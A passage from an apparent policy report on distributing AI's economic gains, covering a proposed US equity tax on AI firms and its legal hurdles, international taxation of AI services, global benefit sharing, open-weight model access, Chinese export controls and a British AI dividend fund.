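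An independent fund with non-voting shares would reduce these conflicts, especially if a separate agency made safety decisions. Norway goes further by investing its fund only abroad, so it has no stake in the domestic companies that Norway regulates. But non-voting shares would not give the public the control that Sanders wants.

### Likely court challenges

Companies would probably challenge an equity tax under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The companies could argue that the same rule covers shares. If they won, the government would have to buy the shares at their market value, which would defeat the purpose of the bill.

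The government could answer that the raisin programme was not a tax. Congress has broad power to tax, and courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking. But few taxes have required owners to give up half of a company or to pay in something other than money, so the precedents do not settle the question.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, with an exception for taxes on income. Dividing a tax this way would be unworkable if the taxed companies were concentrated in a few states. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise, which the rule does not cover, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation. Opponents would reply that a tax on half of a company's shares is really a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the court explicitly declined to decide whether Congress can tax people's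 holdings or wealth without dividing the tax among the states.

Voluntary gifts of shares avoid most of these questions, provided they really are voluntary. A company might feel it had little choice if the same officials were deciding whether it could release its next model.

### Talks with the Trump administration

President Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but officials dropped the idea that year over worries about the national debt. The government has since taken shares in individual companies. In August 2025 it got 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares, which had roughly quadrupled in value by June 2026, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The same method would be harder with AI developers, because they have few federal grants to convert and their shares cost far more.

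Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025. In June 2026 Trump said he would discuss the idea with AI companies, and that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics. Trump, however, wanted the stakes to be voluntary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting the shares in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea.

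In early July, reports of the 5% proposal described the talks as preliminary. By late August, the talks had not led to any announced stake in a leading AI developer. The Financial Times reported that a deal might need an act of Congress, and DeHaven argues that the president cannot create a wealth fund by executive order.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November made a voluntary gift of shares harder. At the company's value after its first day of trading, a 5% stake would have been worth $87.5 billion, and its many new shareholders could sue directors who gave that much away. A company can more easily promise such a gift while it has only a few investors, who can all agree to it.

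Public opinion is one reason some companies are interested in public shareholdings. Axios describes AI as broadly unpopular in the United States, and some industry leaders hope people will like it better if they share in the wealth. But people who dislike AI don't necessarily support a public stake. People may also want a yearly payment without wanting presidential appointees to help run AI companies, so a poll about the payment alone could exaggerate support for Sanders's bill.

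The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. If the new Democratic majority used budget reconciliation to pass it, the rules might force Democrats to drop the commission's power over companies, and Trump could still veto the tax.

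## Whether the gains reach other countries

People use AI all over the world, but a national tax or public shareholding mainly benefits the country that collects it. Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, although the companies in it also sell to foreigners and trained their models on foreign books. Similarly, if a data centre in Virginia processes a question from someone in Kenya, Virginia collects the electricity tax and spends it on its own residents. Partly for this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that taxes alone would distribute the gains from AI well.

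Poorer countries may also lose income because of AI. Many countries became richer by exporting goods made with cheap labour. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could make cheap labour less of an advantage, and that people in rich countries who lost their jobs would buy fewer imports. A government that lost revenue this way could not recover it from foreign AI companies unless it had a right to tax them.

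### Who can tax one subscription

Suppose a translator in a country with no major AI company pays $20 a month for an American chatbot. The seller is either the American parent company or a subsidiary that handles foreign sales, perhaps in Ireland. The seller records the $240 a year as revenue in its own country, while the computers that run the chatbot may be in a third country.

The translator's government can charge value-added tax (VAT) on the sale but often can't tax the seller's profit. ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026) explains that tax treaties usually allow a country to tax that profit only if the seller has an office or other fixed place of business there. Some treaties also let the customer's country tax payments for services, but these clauses mostly cover technical, management and consultancy work.

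The table shows what the government would collect from the subscription in a year under different taxes. It assumes VAT of 15% and a corporate tax rate of 25%.

| Tax | If the company's profit is 20% of revenue | If the company makes no profit |
|---|---|---|
| VAT, added to the price | $36 | $36 |
| Ordinary profit tax, with no local office | $0 | $0 |
| 3% tax on revenue | $7.20 | $7.20 |
| Profit tax on 30% of the profit from the sale | $3.60 | $0 |
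| Profit tax on all the profit from the sale | $12 | $0 |

The 30% in the fourth row comes from a formula in the United Nations' model tax treaty. The company's profit on the subscription is $48. The formula assigns $14.40 of it to the customer's country, and a quarter of $14.40 is $3.60.

VAT raises the most, but the translator probably pays most of it, so it does little to share the company's gains. A tax on revenue is simple and works even if the company is losing money, but it ignores the company's costs. G24 (2026), a group of developing countries, suggests letting companies choose to pay tax on their profit, with a minimum payment based on revenue.

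Another problem for low-income countries is that tax treaties cover only 11% of the services they import, compared with 81% worldwide. Without a treaty, a government can tax the payment under its own law. But ICTD notes that most major exporting countries would not then reduce the company's tax at home. The company would pay tax twice on the same income and might raise its price, so the translator could end up paying this tax too.

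### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax applies to a large technology company's revenue from users in a country, even if the company has no office there. More than a dozen countries have introduced one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Britain's rate is 2%, according to Ingham's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (2026).

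These taxes may not cover AI subscriptions, because governments designed them for an earlier generation of internet companies. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed an EU-wide tax of 3% on companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million and EU digital revenue above €50 million. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, it would apply to income from online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. The list does not include subscription fees for chatbots, although advertisements shown to their users would presumably count.

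The European Commission expects the tax to raise about €5.9 billion a year for the EU budget, or roughly €13 for each resident. France, Italy and Spain could also keep their own taxes. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, says that European sellers, advertisers and app developers end up paying such taxes. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but companies with few competitors can often pass on a tax.

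EU leaders discussed the proposal on 26 November but did not agree on the budget that contains it. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said afterwards that the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026).

President Trump threatened in June to put a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. A small country could lose far more from the tariff than it gained from the tax. If it expected the tax to raise $20 million a year but sold $2 billion of goods to the United States, its exporters would lose $200 million if those sales fell by a tenth. The EU is a much larger market and can retaliate, so it has a better chance of resisting.

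### The OECD minimum tax

Governments have also agreed on a minimum tax through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tax requires corporate groups with revenue of at least €750 million to pay 15% in every country where they operate, as PKF's *Pillar Two US Side-by-Side* (2026) explains. Suppose an AI company books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. The company pays $5 million there and owes another $10 million under the minimum tax. The low-tax country can collect the $10 million. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

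In January 2026, governments exempted groups with American parents from the rules that let those other countries collect the tax. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) says the justification was that US law already taxes such groups robustly enough. The low-tax country can still collect the $10 million, and IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors* (2026) counts 46 qualifying national taxes of this kind. But if that country chooses not to, no other country can collect the money under the OECD rules. The governments will review the arrangement by 2029.

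The minimum tax would do little for the translator's country even without this exemption, because it depends on where companies book their profits rather than where their customers live. The OECD has a separate plan to let customers' countries tax more of those profits, but Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026) describes the talks on it as stalled. Governments have since asked the OECD to plan further work on digital taxation, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

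### A draft treaty at the United Nations

African and other developing countries are negotiating a different agreement at the United Nations. *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) explains that they want multinational companies to pay tax where they do business. A draft from July 2026 would let customers' countries tax "automated digital services", such as search engines and cloud computing, even if the seller had no office there. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) notes that the list of examples is not exhaustive. A chatbot subscription would very probably qualify.

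The draft limits how much a country could charge, but the negotiators have left the maximum rates blank. A company could instead choose to pay tax on a "reasonable allocation" of its profits, which in the translator's case might produce $3.60, $12 or something in between. The draft also covers digital services taxes, so a country that signed might have to lower its own.

ICTD identifies several technical problems. A company might place a few employees in a country so that the government could tax only the small profit those employees earned. A corporate group might leave very little profit in the subsidiary that sells the service. Two countries could also claim tax on the same income. For example, if a Canadian charity bought chatbot subscriptions for teachers in Malawi, Canada could claim the tax because the payer was in Canada, and Malawi could claim it because the users were in Malawi.

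The United States has left the negotiations. The draft would apply to residents of the countries that join, so if Ireland joined, it could cover an AI company's Irish subsidiary, but it would not cover sales made directly by the American parent. Negotiators aim to finish in 2027.

Even a successful treaty would most help countries where many people already pay for AI. A country with 10,000 subscribers like the translator would collect only $72,000 a year from a 3% tax.

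### Other ways to share the gains

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. One reason is that inventors build on knowledge that people in many countries have accumulated over generations. Another is that nobody chooses where they are born. The paper also appeals to human rights, but acknowledges that this argument is weaker once people's basic needs are met, and that it is unclear how far technologists, as opposed to governments, have a duty to help.

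The argument supports sharing, but it doesn't establish what to share. Besides publishing models, companies and governments could share money, access to closed models, or the results of using them.

| What people receive | What they need in order to benefit | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A reliable way to receive or spend it | The donor, unless a contract or law prevents this |
| Use of a closed model | A device, electricity and an internet connection | The provider or its government |
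| Results, such as a new medicine | A way to get the product, such as a clinic | Whoever controls the patent or supply |
| Model weights | Computers, electricity and technical skill | Nobody, for copies people already have |

### Sharing money

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause to benefit humanity as a whole, so its distributor would not have to favour the country where the company was based. At recent profits, though, NVIDIA's donation would be about $1.4 billion, or 17 cents for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. The example company earning $5 trillion in 2060 would donate $488 billion, or about $49 each for ten billion people. If the distributor gave the money only to the poorest tenth, they would receive $488 each.

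A national fund could also share its money abroad, but its own citizens would notice the cost. Sanders's office estimates that his fund could pay each American about $1,000 a year. If the same money went to everyone in the world, each person would receive about $42. The $42 would be worth much more to someone living on $3 a day than to most Americans, but people in other countries can't vote for the members of Congress who would decide how to share the money.

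Governments of leading AI countries might share the gains to get something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit sharing, which can include money, computing power or access to models, as a way to persuade other countries to join a safety agreement. It cites research by Dennis and others suggesting that leading countries might also share benefits to gain more of the world market.

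Offering benefits only to countries that sign an agreement gives rich countries a practical reason to share, but it fits poorly with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument. If everyone has a claim to benefit, people should not lose it because their government refuses to sign. A conditional offer might still help more people than an unconditional one that no country was willing to make.

There is little evidence on who would benefit, because no international AI fund of this size exists. Much would depend on who distributes the money. Equal payments would reach everyone only if the distributor could find and pay people without bank accounts. Grants to governments might never reach the poorest citizens.

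### Free and subsidised access

Free access to AI already reaches far more people than any proposed fund. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people worldwide. Many people use AI without paying, and they don't need to own a powerful computer or know how to run a model.

But use is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that in some countries more than half the population used AI, while adoption was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two billion people lack internet access. A $20 monthly subscription would take more than a fifth of the income of someone living on $3 a day, so the poorest users would have to rely on the free version.

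The number of users is better evidence of reach than of benefit, because someone who asks a chatbot for a joke counts the same as a nurse who uses it to check a dose. Companies have commercial reasons to offer free access, such as selling subscriptions later, but these reasons are weakest where few people will ever be able to pay.

The provider can reduce free use, add advertisements or leave a country. Its government can also block foreigners from using its models, as the United States did with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5. A school abroad that had built its lessons around one of these models would have lost access to it.

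A contract could make access more dependable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that would help spread AI to people whom developers serve poorly, since private companies may not set prices that allow wide access. The paper compares this to buying vaccines in bulk for low-income countries. For example, the body could pay for a million health workers to use a medical assistant for five years at a fixed price. The developer would have guaranteed sales and could not raise the price during that time. However, the health workers could still lose access if the developer's government banned the service.

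### Sharing results instead of models

People can benefit from a model they never use. A company could use a tightly controlled model to find a drug, then let manufacturers sell the drug cheaply everywhere. A weather service could run a model on its own computers and send flood warnings to ordinary phones, reaching even people without the internet.

A company that finds a promising molecule must still test it in the laboratory and in patients, win approval from regulators and arrange for factories to produce the drug. A patent could then let the company charge a high price. To keep the price low in poorer countries, the company could license other manufacturers to supply them. Or governments could promise in advance to buy, say, ten million doses at $3 each, as they have done with some vaccines. The promise would also give the company a reason to work on diseases whose patients could not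 otherwise pay.

Two older inventions show how much it can matter whether an owner shares an invention. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlens, a London family of medical practitioners, invented forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors adopted forceps within about a decade after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device in 1723. Volvo, in contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

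Volvo shared its seat belt design without opening its factories or giving away its other technology, much as an AI company could share a drug but not the model used to develop it. But the seat belt was a small part of what Volvo sold, and an AI company might be less willing to share a drug that could earn it billions.

Sharing results also leaves the model's owner to choose which problems to solve. A company may look for a treatment for baldness before one for a tropical disease, and people without access to the model cannot use it to look for the tropical disease treatment themselves.

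### Downloading models across borders

Open-weight models give people in other countries more independence, because nobody can withdraw the copies they have downloaded. These models can also make taxation easier. If a company in Senegal hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro for paying customers, its profits arise in Senegal and the government can tax them without a new treaty.

But a model of that size needs expensive processors and a steady supply of electricity. A local host would send much of its revenue abroad to pay for chips. If it rented computers from a foreign cloud company instead, its customers would again depend on a foreign supplier. Small models, such as the one that diagnoses cassava disease, avoid much of this cost, but they can't do everything the largest models can.

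The evidence on who benefits from open weights is also incomplete. Nagle and Yue estimate the possible savings for the whole market but do not show how much would go to poorer countries. Countries with the most AI customers have the most to save, so rich countries may well get the largest gains in dollars. But a free model could be worth more to a clinic with no affordable alternative than the small amount the clinic saves.

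### China's draft export controls

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so other countries' access to new ones depends partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

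Countries could therefore keep using the models they already have, but the exemption does not guarantee access to new ones. If a new model used a listed technology that was not yet public, its developer might need a licence before publishing the weights. The effect will depend on how often officials refuse licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

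The draft covers running a restricted model on computers overseas, but not using it through a website, app or API. A foreign hospital could therefore send questions to a restricted model in China more easily than run the model on its own machines. This would protect China's income from AI services but make its customers more dependent on those services.

These rules could still change before they take effect. Until then, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

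### A British AI dividend fund

A country without the largest AI companies may still own things those companies need. In *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public wealth fund that would expand Britain's Sovereign AI Fund. The fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help private companies create value.

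Electricity is Britain's clearest bargaining chip. Another 315 data-centre projects had applied for grid connections by July 2026, though Byrne cautions that some were probably speculative or duplicates. Grid operators were offering companies such as Microsoft connection dates as late as 2033. A company might willingly give the public some shares in return for a connection five years earlier. Sanders, by contrast, would require companies to hand over half their shares without payment.

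Byrne's main concern is public support. He cites a May 2026 poll by King's College London in which 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly. Byrne wants British businesses to adopt AI faster, and he thinks workers will be more willing to use it if they expect to gain from it.

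The size of the dividend would depend on which companies gave up shares. If the fund received 5% of a data-centre company worth £2 billion, its stake would be worth £100 million, or about £1.45 for each British resident. Shares in AI developers could be worth far more, but a developer that only rents space in a British data centre might not need to offer any. Companies could also build in a neighbouring country that did not ask for shares.

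Byrne describes Britain as the world's third-largest AI market, which gives it more influence than most countries have. A poor country with frequent power cuts and few paying customers could not negotiate the same deal. A British fund would also have no duty to share its dividends with that country's people.
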